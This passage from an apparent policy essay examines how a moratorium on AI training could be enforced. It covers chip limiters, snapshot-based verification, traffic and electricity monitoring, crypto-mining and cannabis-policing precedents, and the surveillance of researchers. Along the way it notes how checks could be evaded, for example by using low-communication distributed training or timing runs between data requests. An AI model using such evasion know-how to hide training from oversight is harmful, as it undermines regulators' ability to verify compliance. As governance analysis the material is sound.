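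The first version lasted weeks, because in March Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without the restriction. In May it began selling new cards with an improved limiter. By August, independent programmers had restored about 70 percent of the normal mining speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored all of it. The improved limiter worked as intended for about three months and partly for another nine. In September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and Nvidia removed the limiter from its drivers the next month.

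A limiter on AI training might do better in some ways than Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining. Evading Nvidia's limiter was legal and immediately profitable for miners, and the limiter didn't depend on tamper-resistant hardware. But Nvidia had an easier problem. Ethereum mining was one fixed, publicly documented calculation, while AI training consists largely of matrix multiplication, which inference, scientific software and many modern games also use. Nvidia also lost very little when the limiter failed, and could correct mistakes in the next batch of cards.

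The way the limiter failed is also a bad sign for a ban, because only a few people had to work out how to defeat it and everyone else could download their software. If a control on home computers failed the same way, the number of people able to carry out a forbidden training run could rise from a handful to millions in a day.

### Shavit's snapshots

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what a chip has been training. Later work on verification built on this early design. The chip's firmware would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights in its memory, which inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model.

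Inspectors would then visit a random sample of chips and read their snapshots. The developer would have to show which declared training run each snapshot came from. To check this, inspectors would repeat a short stretch of that run from one saved version of the model and see whether the result matched the next saved version. No honest record would explain the snapshots from a hidden run. The scheme also needs a register of chips, so that nobody can stockpile chips that inspectors never sample.

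Random sampling saves inspectors a great deal of work when a run uses many chips. If they examine a share s of all registered chips, and an illegal run used k of them:

chance of examining at least one of the chips = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Chips used in the illegal run | Share of all chips to examine for a 95 percent chance | Examinations in a country with a million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
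| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 16 | 17% | 170,000 |
| 1 | 95% | 950,000 |

These figures assume that every chip used for banned training has a snapshot that would reveal it. For small training runs, inspectors would have to check nearly every chip, even with sampling. Shavit intended the scheme for large collections of specialized chips and deliberately excluded consumer devices.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud, tested parts of this idea by checking developers' records of how they had trained small language models. The methods caught a wide variety of falsified records, including every type of attack known from earlier research. But the developers in these experiments had handed over a record to check, which nobody running an undeclared model on an unregistered chip would do.

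### What network operators can see

Internet providers already watch traffic to and from almost every building. Encryption hides what people send, but the provider can still see how much data passes, when, and which addresses the computers connect to. A virtual private network, which relays traffic through another computer, hides the final address as well.

Classifying encrypted traffic from these traces works very well in some laboratory tests. Mohammad Lotfollahi and colleagues trained a program called Deep Packet on a public collection of recorded traffic. It correctly identified 98 percent of the traffic from each application on average, and 94 percent when sorting traffic into types such as chat and video. But *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (2025), by Yuqi Zhao and colleagues, reexamined a newer group of programs with reported accuracies of up to 98 percent and found that they owed much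 of their success to flaws in how researchers had prepared the data. The programs performed poorly once those flaws were removed.

Accuracy is also lower on real users' traffic. In 2022, Giovanni Cherubin, Rob Jansen and Carmela Troncoso tested whether an observer could tell which websites people were visiting through Tor, a network that hides its users' destinations. Accuracy was above 95 percent when the observer was watching for only five popular sites, but it did not exceed 80 percent for 25 sites or 60 percent for 100.

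None of these experiments covered AI training. The closest is Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), which concerns inference. Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or recorded encrypted conversations with 28 language models and used the size and timing of the data to identify conversations about a chosen topic, such as money laundering. In a simulation with one such conversation for every 10,000 others, they could identify 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations for many of the models without any false alarms. So encrypted traffic can reveal a lot about how someone is using a chatbot, which sends its answers over the internet a few words at a time. But training on a single machine produces hardly any traffic once the data is there.

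Distributed training produces traffic because the sites must keep exchanging updates. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes experiments in which four servers, each with eight H100s, trained models of up to a billion weights while communicating about 500 times less than in standard training. A copy of a billion-weight model takes up about two gigabytes. If a site sent one every hour and a half, it would average around three megabits per second, less than many people use to watch a film. A model a hundred times larger would need a hundred times as much traffic, and an internet provider might well notice that coming from a house.

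Seferis and Fist are more optimistic about cloud companies, which can also see how many chips a customer rents, how fast data moves between them and how much energy they use. They argue that this is enough to recognize training even if a customer splits a run among several accounts or disguises it as something else. Their argument depends on assumptions about what cloud companies record and share, including that the companies report large jobs to a regulator. Their aim is also modest, since they would consider the system "effectively safe" if it made an illegal run take three years or more, by which time other developers would have moved ahead. But under a moratorium other developers are not supposed to move ahead, and three years is a small part of a decades-long ban.

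Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting network connections rather than interpreting the traffic. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links among themselves but a slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires sending little data, but could not efficiently join a distributed training run. Inspectors would need access to the site but would not need to see the code. The limit would not stop the 128 chips from training a smaller model on their own.

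### Answering only whether a rule was kept

Supporters of monitoring have a reply to the complaint that it would expose everyone's work. In principle, a system can check whether someone obeyed a rule and report nothing else. Combining Shavit's snapshots with the trusted computers that Baker and colleagues propose gives a fairly complete example:

1. Each chip regularly computes a short fingerprint of its memory, signs it and adds the time. Any change in the memory would change the fingerprint, but nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the contents.
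2. The owner keeps the code, data and intermediate models in encrypted storage, and gives the inspector only fingerprints of these files, so that the owner can't alter them later without detection.
3. The inspector chooses some of the chips' fingerprints at random.
4. The owner sends the matching files to a small cluster that both sides have examined and that has no connection to the outside.
5. The cluster reruns a short piece of each declared job, checks the results against the fingerprints, and adds up the computation used.
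6. It reports "rule kept" or "rule broken" and then erases the files.

The inspector also has to check that the declared jobs explain nearly all of the time the chips were running. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours at half speed. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so its owner would have to account for at least 96 percent of those hours to rule out such a run in that month. If algorithms improved threefold a year, after two years the owner would have to account for more than 99.5 percent to rule out training an equally capable model. The inspector would also have to add up the unexplained hours across months.

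Much of the technology for this monitoring doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted cluster "a tall order", because each government would have to be sure that the other had not hidden anything in the hardware. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need ways to recognize code and data designed to fool a partial rerun, and better estimates of how much work a cluster should be able to do. AI chips can also give slightly different results when they run the same calculation twice, so a cheat could blame the chips when a rerun doesn't match.

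A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted cluster. It lets a developer prove a statement about a calculation without revealing the data behind it. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a proof for AI training in 2024 and tested it on an image-recognition network with ten million weights. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, but producing it took 15 minutes for each training step. A graphics card can do the step itself in a fraction of a second, and large language models have thousands of times as many weights.

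The privacy-preserving reply is a good one for declared data centers, and money and engineering might solve its remaining problems. It does less to protect people from a government that changes the rule. The same machinery could report whether an owner had trained a model on banned political writings, and a "yes" would be enough for an arrest even if the inspector learned nothing else.

### Home computers

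A simpler version might suit home computers: a tamper-resistant meter in each graphics card that counts its arithmetic and reports only whether the total has passed a limit. A home computer with a third of an H100's power would need a year of constant work to reach 10²² FLOP, and someone who played demanding games for four hours a day would take at least six years. With an annual limit at that level, the meter would reveal almost nothing about ordinary people and would seldom flag an innocent one.

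But the limit would have to fall as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, the gamer would reach the lowered limit within eight months after two years, and in about nine days after five years. The meter would then flag millions of innocent people, and the authorities would have to find out what each of them had been computing. They would also have to collect or replace every older card without a meter.

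Scher and colleagues would not take this approach because they object to monitoring home computers on moral as well as practical grounds. They give no further argument for the moral objection, and don't say whether they would still hold it if a meter reported only "yes" or "no". They rely instead on restricting research to keep home computers harmless. If that research continued anyway, they would have to accept the monitoring or give up on the ban.

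## What the policing of hidden crypto mines and cannabis farms shows

Several governments have searched for hidden cryptocurrency mines and indoor cannabis farms, which are small operations that use a lot of electricity. They are the closest precedents for illegal AI training in homes and shops, which no government has yet had to search for. Police have used many of the tools that a moratorium would rely on, including electricity records, heat cameras, network data and informers.

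### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run machines that make trillions of guesses a second at a number puzzle. Whoever finds an answer adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and earns new coins. The rate of guessing is called the hashrate. Most miners join pools, which combine their machines' work and split the reward.

China's share of the world's hashrate was above 65 percent in April 2020 and 46 percent a year later, according to Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance figures reported by ForkLog. In May 2021, a committee of China's cabinet called for a crackdown on mining, and the main mining provinces closed their farms over the next few weeks. Inner Mongolia opened a telephone line for tips about hidden ones. Sichuan gave electricity companies two days to cut off 26 named sites. In September, the national government barred new mining projects, ordered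 local officials to phase out the remaining ones, and declared all cryptocurrency trading illegal.

Jiangsu province's telecommunications regulator looked for crypto miners by searching for internet traffic to known mining pools, which miners have to communicate with regularly. It found about 4,500 internet addresses being used for mining. Around a fifth belonged to government bodies, universities and companies. Outsiders who wanted free computing had hacked some of these organizations.

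After the ban, Cambridge's estimate of China's share of the world's hashrate fell to zero in July and August 2021. Forkast reports that China's hashrate then jumped to 30 exahashes (30 quintillion guesses) per second in September. By January 2022 China had 21.1 percent of the world's hashrate, second to the United States with 37.8 percent. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributes the recovery to covert operations.

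Nobody could have built that much capacity in a month during a crackdown, so the estimate of zero was probably wrong. Cambridge's estimates come from pools that agree to share their miners' apparent locations. They leave out other pools and put miners in the wrong country if they relay traffic through a foreign computer. Chinese miners apparently did this until they thought it was safe to stop, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. Cambridge had already warned that rerouted traffic was probably inflating its figures for Germany and Ireland.

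The ban still had a large effect. Anyone can estimate the total hashrate from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, and the total fell by about half between May and July 2021, roughly the share that China had held. Most Chinese machines must therefore have stopped for a while. Some went abroad and others restarted in secret. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) points out that China's share was already falling before the ban, so that share overstates what the ban achieved.

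Cambridge's newest figure for China is still from January 2022. Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor, put China's share at about 14 percent in October 2025. That estimate is rough too, but it suggests that China still had one of the world's largest mining industries after four years of prohibition, despite its very extensive police powers.

Part of the reason was that local officials didn't always want to find the miners. Xiao Yi, a senior official in Jiangxi province, received a life sentence in 2023 for bribery and abuse of power, which included helping a mining company that had used about a tenth of one city's electricity. China's experience is therefore better evidence of what a state will tolerate than of what it could detect if it tried its hardest.

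Researchers noticed the hidden mines only because Bitcoin has a public tally of the work miners do. AI training has no such tally, so outsiders could not use a worldwide total to calculate that, say, a fifth of forbidden training was happening in one country.

### Iran and Malaysia

Iran has licensed cryptocurrency mining since 2019, but electricity is so heavily subsidized that most miners prefer to run without a license. In May 2021, after a series of blackouts, President Hassan Rouhani banned all mining for four months and said that 85 percent of it was unlicensed. The state power company, Tavanir, checks meters for unusual consumption and pays members of the public a small bounty for each illegal machine they report. Miners have hidden machines in factories, mosques and schools, where power is especially cheap or free. In 2021 the head of the Tehran Stock Exchange resigned after mining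 machines were found in the exchange's building.

By August 2024 the Iranian authorities had found about 230,000 illegal mining machines. The government's internet shutdown during the conflict with Israel in June 2025 gave a hint of how many they had missed, because it cut miners off from the Bitcoin network. Officials said that more than 900,000 illegal machines had gone offline and that electricity demand had dropped by 2,400 megawatts. Offices and factories had also closed, which would have reduced demand too, so the machine count may be too high. A few weeks later another official estimate put the number of active machines at 427,000, over 95 percent of them illegal. If the seized machines stayed out of use, these estimates imply that the authorities had found between a fifth and just over a third of the illegal machines.

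Mining is legal in Malaysia if the miner pays for the electricity, so the police are looking for theft. Between 2020 and August 2025, the national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 places where miners had bypassed their meters, at a cost of 4.6 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion). It has put meters on local substations to compare the electricity going into a neighborhood with the amount customers pay for. Drones then scan rows of shops and empty houses for unexplained heat, and officers on foot carry sensors that pick up irregular power use. Some miners line their rooms with heat shields or cover the noise of the fans with recordings of birdsong, which neighbors have reported to the police.

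Detected cases of electricity theft by crypto mines in Malaysia rose from 610 in 2018 to 2,397 in 2024. Either better detection or more theft could explain the rise, and there is no independent count of the country's hidden mines to show which.

### Sacramento's electricity records

Police use of household electricity records to find indoor cannabis is best documented in Sacramento, California, because a lawsuit there produced years of internal emails. Californian adults may grow up to six cannabis plants at home, but larger indoor farms are illegal. These farms use powerful lamps, usually for 18 hours a day for young plants and 12 for mature ones, so their electricity use follows a regular pattern.

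The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned utility, supplies about 650,000 customers. Nearly all have smart meters, which record hourly electricity use and report it every four hours. From 2014, police asked SMUD several times a year for lists of every household in certain zip codes that used more than a set amount of electricity. They didn't need to suspect anyone on the list beforehand. SMUD gave police more than 33,000 tips over about a decade, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that helped bring the lawsuit.

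The cut-off fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. An average American home uses about 900, but large homes and those with electric heating can use far more. One SMUD analyst admitted to using 3,500 the previous month.

The City of Sacramento (2025) told the court that growers had switched to more efficient equipment to avoid detection, so the police had to look for lower electricity use. EFF's *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025), which the city agreed to, records the requests. In one zip code, 95824, SMUD listed 212 addresses in September 2017. On April 2, 2019, an analyst sent four, commenting that this was "scraping the bottom of the barrel". The police had already started asking for households that used between 3,000 and 3,999 kilowatt-hours. Later that month SMUD sent 128 addresses in the same zip code, covering anyone who had gone above 3,000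 at any time in the past year. The police couldn't tell from the shrinking list whether growers had quit, moved away or cut their use to below the old threshold, and lowering the threshold brought in many more households whatever the reason.

A second filter, for a 12-hour or 18-hour pattern, made the lists much shorter. In October 2023 about 4,800 households in the city were above the cut-off, but only four also showed one of these patterns. Three later lists had nine, six and nine names. The city says that a civilian employee handled the long lists and that police officers saw only the short ones. For households below 8,000 kilowatt-hours, police generally sent a letter giving the customer 30 days to correct any violation. Above that level they usually investigated without a warning.

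This is the most encouraging result in the case for anyone who wants to search electricity records without troubling thousands of innocent people. But SMUD still had to examine everyone's data to produce those four names, and the city did not dispute that even filtered lists sometimes included people who grew no cannabis. It mentioned heated swimming pools, Christmas lights and cryptocurrency mining as possible explanations. The city then argued that such ambiguous data revealed too little about life inside a home to be private.

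SMUD's *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025) likewise says that the meters can't identify particular devices and that any explanation of a customer's high use is a guess. It adds that customers can pay for a traditional meter instead. About 700 had one, compared with 750,000 smart meters in use.

Nearly 97 percent of the police department's investigations into illegal growing began with SMUD's data. The figure shows how much the police depended on the utility, but not how many farms they missed, because they were unlikely to notice a grower who stayed below the cut-off.

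### The wrong houses

CapRadio, Sacramento's public radio station, found that growers had converted hundreds of houses into cannabis farms. Its reporters also read more than 40 search warrant applications from 2018 and 2019 and found that police often did little to check a tip before applying. Officers cited "Beware of Dog" signs and fences as evidence. They treated metal bars on the front windows as typical of a farm, but one officer argued that a house without them was suspicious too, because growers might fortify the windows from inside. Some applications, which became public court documents, included electricity data about neighbors whom nobody suspected.

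Alfonso Nguyen, a college counselor who uses a wheelchair, was one of the people who sued. In EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, he describes two visits from sheriff's deputies. On the first, a deputy pushed his wheelchair aside and searched the house without a warrant. On the second, deputies told him that SMUD had reported his electricity use. They accused him of growing cannabis and threatened to arrest him. Nguyen has never grown cannabis and uses extra electricity because of a spinal injury. He says SMUD later admitted sharing his data, but SMUD's court brief denied that the data sharing at issue had included him.

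The city also fined property owners $500 for every plant over the limit, even if a tenant had grown them. It issued more than $100 million in fines from 2017 but collected only about a tenth, because most owners appealed. Zuhu Wang, a retired bus driver whose tenant had grown hundreds of plants, was fined over $137,000. In 2022 the city settled with him for $45,000 plus $650,000 in legal fees, and agreed to warn owners before fining them.

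The searches fell disproportionately on people of Asian descent, who make up 18 percent of Sacramento's residents but received 86 percent of the penalties between 2017 and 2019, according to figures quoted by Reason. EFF reports that SMUD analysts gave "4k, Asian" as a reason for suspecting one home and "multiple Asians have reported there" for another. It also says a police official removed non-Asian names from a list before passing it on. SMUD denies any scheme to discriminate and says the "multiple Asians" remark came in an email exchange that began with a tip describing the suspects as Asian. Even so, the meters recorded only electricity use, and the people reading the lists could add their own assumptions about who looked guilty.

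In November 2025 a judge ruled that SMUD had broken a state privacy law. The law lets a utility share data for an ongoing investigation, and SMUD had printed that phrase on the form police filled in. The judge found that regularly requesting the data of whole zip codes, without any report of a crime, "is not an ongoing investigation", as EFF quotes the ruling. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) ordered SMUD to stop supplying zip-code lists unless there is an ongoing investigation. It rejected the claim that the program violated the state constitution and all claims against the city and its police chief.

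A search of California's electricity records for hidden AI chips would resemble the Sacramento program, since authorities would be looking through everyone's data to find out whether a crime had happened at all. The state's public utilities would probably need a new law to allow it. The decision would not stop police from requesting records about a particular house they already had reason to investigate.

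### Would the same methods find AI training?

The Sacramento cut-off would easily catch the largest cluster that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored, which is sixteen H100s. With cooling, they use almost 14,000 kilowatt-hours a month, about five times the cut-off. An average home could run two H100s and stay just below the cut-off, but a third would put it over.

But the police would need a different filter to find training runs, which draw nearly constant power and would be missed by a search for 12-hour and 18-hour cycles. A search for constant power would also pick up cryptocurrency miners, who often use power in a consistent pattern and can set up almost anywhere, according to the American Public Power Association's *Managing New Electric Loads*. Where mining is legal, this would add a large group of innocent suspects.

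An AI cut-off would also have to fall much faster than Sacramento's, which fell by 60 percent in nine years. If chips keep getting more efficient at their recent pace, police would need to lower the AI cut-off by 60 percent about every two years to keep catching equally powerful clusters.

| | Bitcoin mine | Cannabis farm in a house | Cluster of sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | About 3 kW per machine | Often 4 kW or more on average | About 19 kW |
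| Daily pattern | Constant | 12 or 18 hours of light | Constant |
| Noise, heat and smell | Loud fans, much heat | Heat and smell | Loud fans, much heat |
| Contact with outsiders | Constant traffic to a pool or the Bitcoin network | Buyers | Little or none during training |
| Usual motive | Profit | Profit | Profit, prestige, belief or malice |
| Number of offenders | Thousands of sites in Malaysia alone | Hundreds of houses in Sacramento | Unknown, but few people have the skills |
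| Harm if police miss one | Lost electricity | Illegal cannabis, some risk of fire or violence | Possibly a catastrophe |

Heat and noise would help the police find hidden AI chips about as much as they help them find crypto mines and cannabis farms. The bigger difference is the motive to steal electricity. Electricity is a miner's main running cost, so miners look for subsidized power or steal it, and the authorities find them by looking for the missing electricity. A year's electricity for sixteen H100s would cost about $25,000 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a twentieth of the price of the chips, so their owner could pay the bill. Comparing electricity supplied with electricity paid for, as Malaysia does, would then reveal no theft.

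Miners and growers also have to keep operating to make money, which gives the police new chances to find them every month. Someone training a forbidden model could switch off the machines after a single run. In its later years, the Sacramento program requested data about every three months, and each request covered only the month before. A six-week training run could fall entirely within the roughly two months that no request covered. Police could close this gap by checking continuously, but that would require keeping and searching a much fuller record of every household's electricity use.

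### How good is good enough?

If Malaysia's electricity company found and closed nine out of ten illegal mines of similar size, it would stop about nine-tenths of the theft. Each mine it missed would cost a little money, and the company could keep looking for it the next year. Judged by the share of mining it stopped, even China's leaky ban achieved a good deal.

For AI training, as for Bostrom's easy nukes, the important number could be the chance that anyone at all succeeds. If n groups each attempt a forbidden run, and police independently stop each one in time with probability d, then:

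chance that at least one run is completed = 1 − dⁿ

| Share of runs that police stop | 2 attempts | 20 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 19% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

A police force that stopped nine in ten attempts would probably still miss at least one out of 20. The mining crackdowns provide no evidence that electricity meters, drones and informers could enable police to stop 99 percent of attempts, let alone 99.9 percent.

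The conclusion is much weaker if most forbidden runs would be harmless. If 20 runs were attempted and each completed run had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping nine in ten of them would reduce the overall risk from about 18 percent to 2 percent. Detection as good as that achieved against miners would then be well worth having, though still not enough for people who think no such risk is acceptable.

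The number of attempts matters as much as the rate of detection, and AI training may be easier to police in this respect. Almost anyone can buy a mining machine and plug it in, and many people can learn to grow cannabis. Few people have the skills to train an advanced model, even if they can get the chips. Stopping 90 percent of runs when there are two attempts gives almost as good a result as stopping 99 percent when there are 20. Police could also investigate everyone on a short list of capable people, which would be impossible with 650,000 electricity customers.

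However, a small pool of offenders makes general searches less efficient, because police would have to examine just as many innocent households to find fewer guilty ones. Skilled offenders may also hide better than the average miner, and they could stop being scarce if someone published a complete training program that others only had to run. A small pool therefore helps mainly because police can watch the people who have the skills, and only while those skills remain rare.

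## Past and proposed monitoring of researchers

Once a dangerous training run fits on a home computer, police will rarely find it through sales records or electricity bills. But people still have to carry out the run and discover the methods that make such a small run possible. Barnett thinks governments wanting to restrain AI progress for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research as well as hardware. To enforce limits on research, they would have to know what researchers are working on. Governments have already tried to learn this about weapons scientists, foreign employees and university professors.

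### What Article IX would require

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on training AI outside monitored facilities and on designing better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. An international body would decide which restricted projects to prohibit and which to allow under supervision, and could move the boundary later.

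Under Article IX of the draft, each country would assign an agency to get to know researchers in neighboring fields, tell them what is off limits, and punish violations. The agency would also run a secure channel for anyone who accidentally made a forbidden discovery.

American and Chinese officials would then verify that other countries were enforcing the rules. They could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it, and these people's own governments could supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct. The officials could also monitor where these people work and place auditors inside high-risk organizations, including former AI laboratories and projects that closely resemble forbidden ones.

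The draft lets each country set the size of the penalties but requires them to be severe enough to deter. Scher and colleagues cite the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In a footnote, they suggest that countries might explore making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity. Article IX doesn't say how often officials would interview a researcher, or whether the researcher could refuse.

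### How many people that would mean

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors named in the publications for six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, to get 2,708, then allowed for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish no such lists. A much smaller group may be essential to developing leading models. David Luan, who then led Amazon's research on general AI, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the enormous computing budget this requires.

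Wider definitions produce far larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main chip companies employ about a million. Scher and colleagues estimate that several million to tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Their evidence includes the 8 million users of the model-sharing website Hugging Face and the 4.8 million students who have taken one popular online course.

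If officials interviewed each person four times a year, and each interview took one official a full day, including preparation and notes, an official who worked 200 days a year could cover 50 people.

Interviews would also cast suspicion on innocent people. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates how many with a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies. A lie-detector test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent employees, or 16 percent. Interviewers who could compare answers with employment and computing records might do better than a lie detector, so the last column below is only a rough guide.

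| Group | People | Interviewers needed | Innocent people flagged, at 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust to develop a leading model | 150 | 3 | 24 |
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | 5,000 | 100 | 800 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 1,400 | 11,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | 20,000 | 160,000 |
| People with basic technical AI skills | 10 million | 200,000 | 1.6 million |

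Which row applies depends on what the authorities are trying to stop. If only a few thousand people can invent better training methods, a hundred interviewers could keep in touch with all of them. But if someone has already turned those methods into a program that others only have to run, millions of people could carry out a forbidden training run. Interviewing them all would take a staff more than five times the size of the FBI. Watching researchers is therefore most practical early in a ban, when it might still prevent the discoveries that would make home training dangerous.

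The group might also shrink over a long ban as people retired without training successors. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on know-how that people pass on by working together, and that the skill could fade if nobody practiced it. AI researchers have such know-how too, but they also leave behind working code that a newcomer can run and study at home.

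### Paying weapons scientists to stay put

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid these scientists to do peaceful research. A sister center opened in Ukraine. Scher and colleagues cite the Moscow center as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment and paying people who lose their jobs because of a ban.

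The GAO, which audits federal programs for the US Congress, gives the fullest account of the monitoring in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001). At least once during each project, the centers' staff spent a day at the institute interviewing scientists in private, comparing timesheets with financial reports and looking at results. Scientists received their pay only after the centers checked their quarterly financial reports. American auditors made 84 further checks in 1999 and 2000, 44 of them with technical experts.

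These checks caught mostly minor problems, such as accounting errors. Some scientists had charged for the hours budgeted rather than the hours they worked, but on many projects the technical experts concluded that scientists had probably worked longer than they claimed. Officials in Ukraine said their most serious case was a scientist who had charged for time he spent in the hospital and repaid the money. When some scientists at one Russian institute couldn't show that they had done the work they charged for, the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute resolved the problem.

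The auditors could examine only the funded projects, so they could have missed worse conduct elsewhere. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists spent 100 days or less on these projects. They could spend the rest of the year on other work, including Russian nuclear weapons research, and the centers had no right to ask about it. Auditors also had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit. Four military biology institutes never applied for money, so the program had no access to their scientists.

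The program was cheap. By early 2001 the United States had spent $134 million on projects that employed about 9,700 senior scientists, or about $14,000 per scientist over seven years. Senior scientists earned $20 to $22 a day, at least five times the average wage in Russia. Paying AI researchers would cost far more, but $500,000 a year for each of the 5,000 at leading companies would come to $2.5 billion a year, less than the price of one very large data center.

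It is harder to establish whether the money prevented anyone from helping a foreign weapons program. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarizes Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber's survey of more than 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. Among scientists without a Western grant, 25 percent said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work, compared with 12 percent of those with one.

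The grants may not explain all of this large difference, because scientists who already wanted to work with the West were probably more likely to apply for Western money. The survey also measured what people said they would consider, not what they did. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes. The State Department program being evaluated paid for the survey.

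Some expertise may have leaked anyway. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* cites a 1995 newspaper report that Iran had made rapid progress by hiring Russian biological weapons experts. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) discusses Danilenko, a scientist who once worked at a Soviet nuclear weapons institute and who denies helping Iran's nuclear program. GAO told Congress in November 2001 that such programs had difficulty proving they were stopping the spread of expertise.

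Payments can also attract people they were not meant for. GAO examined projects in a similar US Energy Department program that involved about 6,450 scientists, and more than half of them did not claim any weapons experience. Officials at ten weapons institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Paying former AI laboratories to do harmless work could similarly keep together the teams that a ban was meant to break up.

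The most useful lesson for a moratorium is that inspectors can get scientists to cooperate honestly by paying them well. But inspectors learn little about what scientists do in their spare time, when a researcher with a home computer would be most likely to break the rules.

### Licensing what foreigners may learn

If a company in California shows or describes controlled technical data to a foreign employee, American export law deems the data to have been exported to that employee's country, and the company may need a license first. The law exempts most research that scientists intend to publish. Scher and colleagues mention the rule as a legal framework the United States could use to contain AI research.

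The rule has depended mainly on employers to apply for licenses. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the Commerce Department approved 822 of these licenses in fiscal year 2001 and rejected three. To find companies that hadn't applied, officials searched thousands of visa applications and chose 160 cases to investigate, but they had no system for tracking the outcomes. Almost all the licenses came with security conditions, such as limits on what the employee could see. Officials seldom visited companies to check compliance, partly because they had too few staff and partly because some conditions were hard to enforce.

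Prosecutors have occasionally charged someone as a warning to others. In 2009 a judge sentenced J. Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison under a related law on military technology. Roth had let graduate students from China and Iran work on an Air Force drone project, even though a university official had warned him that the data were restricted. The case shows how useful an informed colleague can be, but Roth worked openly with students on a government contract. Someone doing forbidden research alone would have no such colleague.

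### China's travel approvals

China has begun to treat its leading AI researchers as strategic assets. It had long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that it had extended the restrictions to staff at private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to the report, which ThePrint carried as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), some founders, researchers and executives now need official approval before going abroad. The authorities choose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer.

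The restrictions grew within months. According to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), new border rules that took effect on September 15 let the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, and that officials planned to add more people to the list. Bloomberg's sources did not describe a complete ban on travel, and it was unclear how many families the rule covered.

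China has not published figures on how many people it has listed or how many leaks it has prevented. Listing people may make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit and keep good engineers, and ambitious engineers may emigrate early in their careers, before anyone thinks them important enough to list.

These controls are meant to keep expertise away from the United States, and they do nothing to stop AI research inside China. Even so, travel approval is the obvious way to stop researchers from escaping Article IX by moving to a country that refuses to cooperate. Scientists could then lose the freedom to leave their country because of what they know. A government that wanted to staff a secret AI program would also already have a list of the best people and a way to keep them from leaving. Barnett thinks foreign intelligence agencies might notice if a few top researchers disappeared from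 public work, but that would be harder if those researchers had already stopped traveling.

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft. Investigators increasingly focused on universities, where many cases depended on whether a professor had reported Chinese funding or a Chinese job on a grant application.

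In December 2021, MIT Technology Review published a database of 77 cases. Only about a quarter included a charge of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, although many others were outside the country and had never faced trial.

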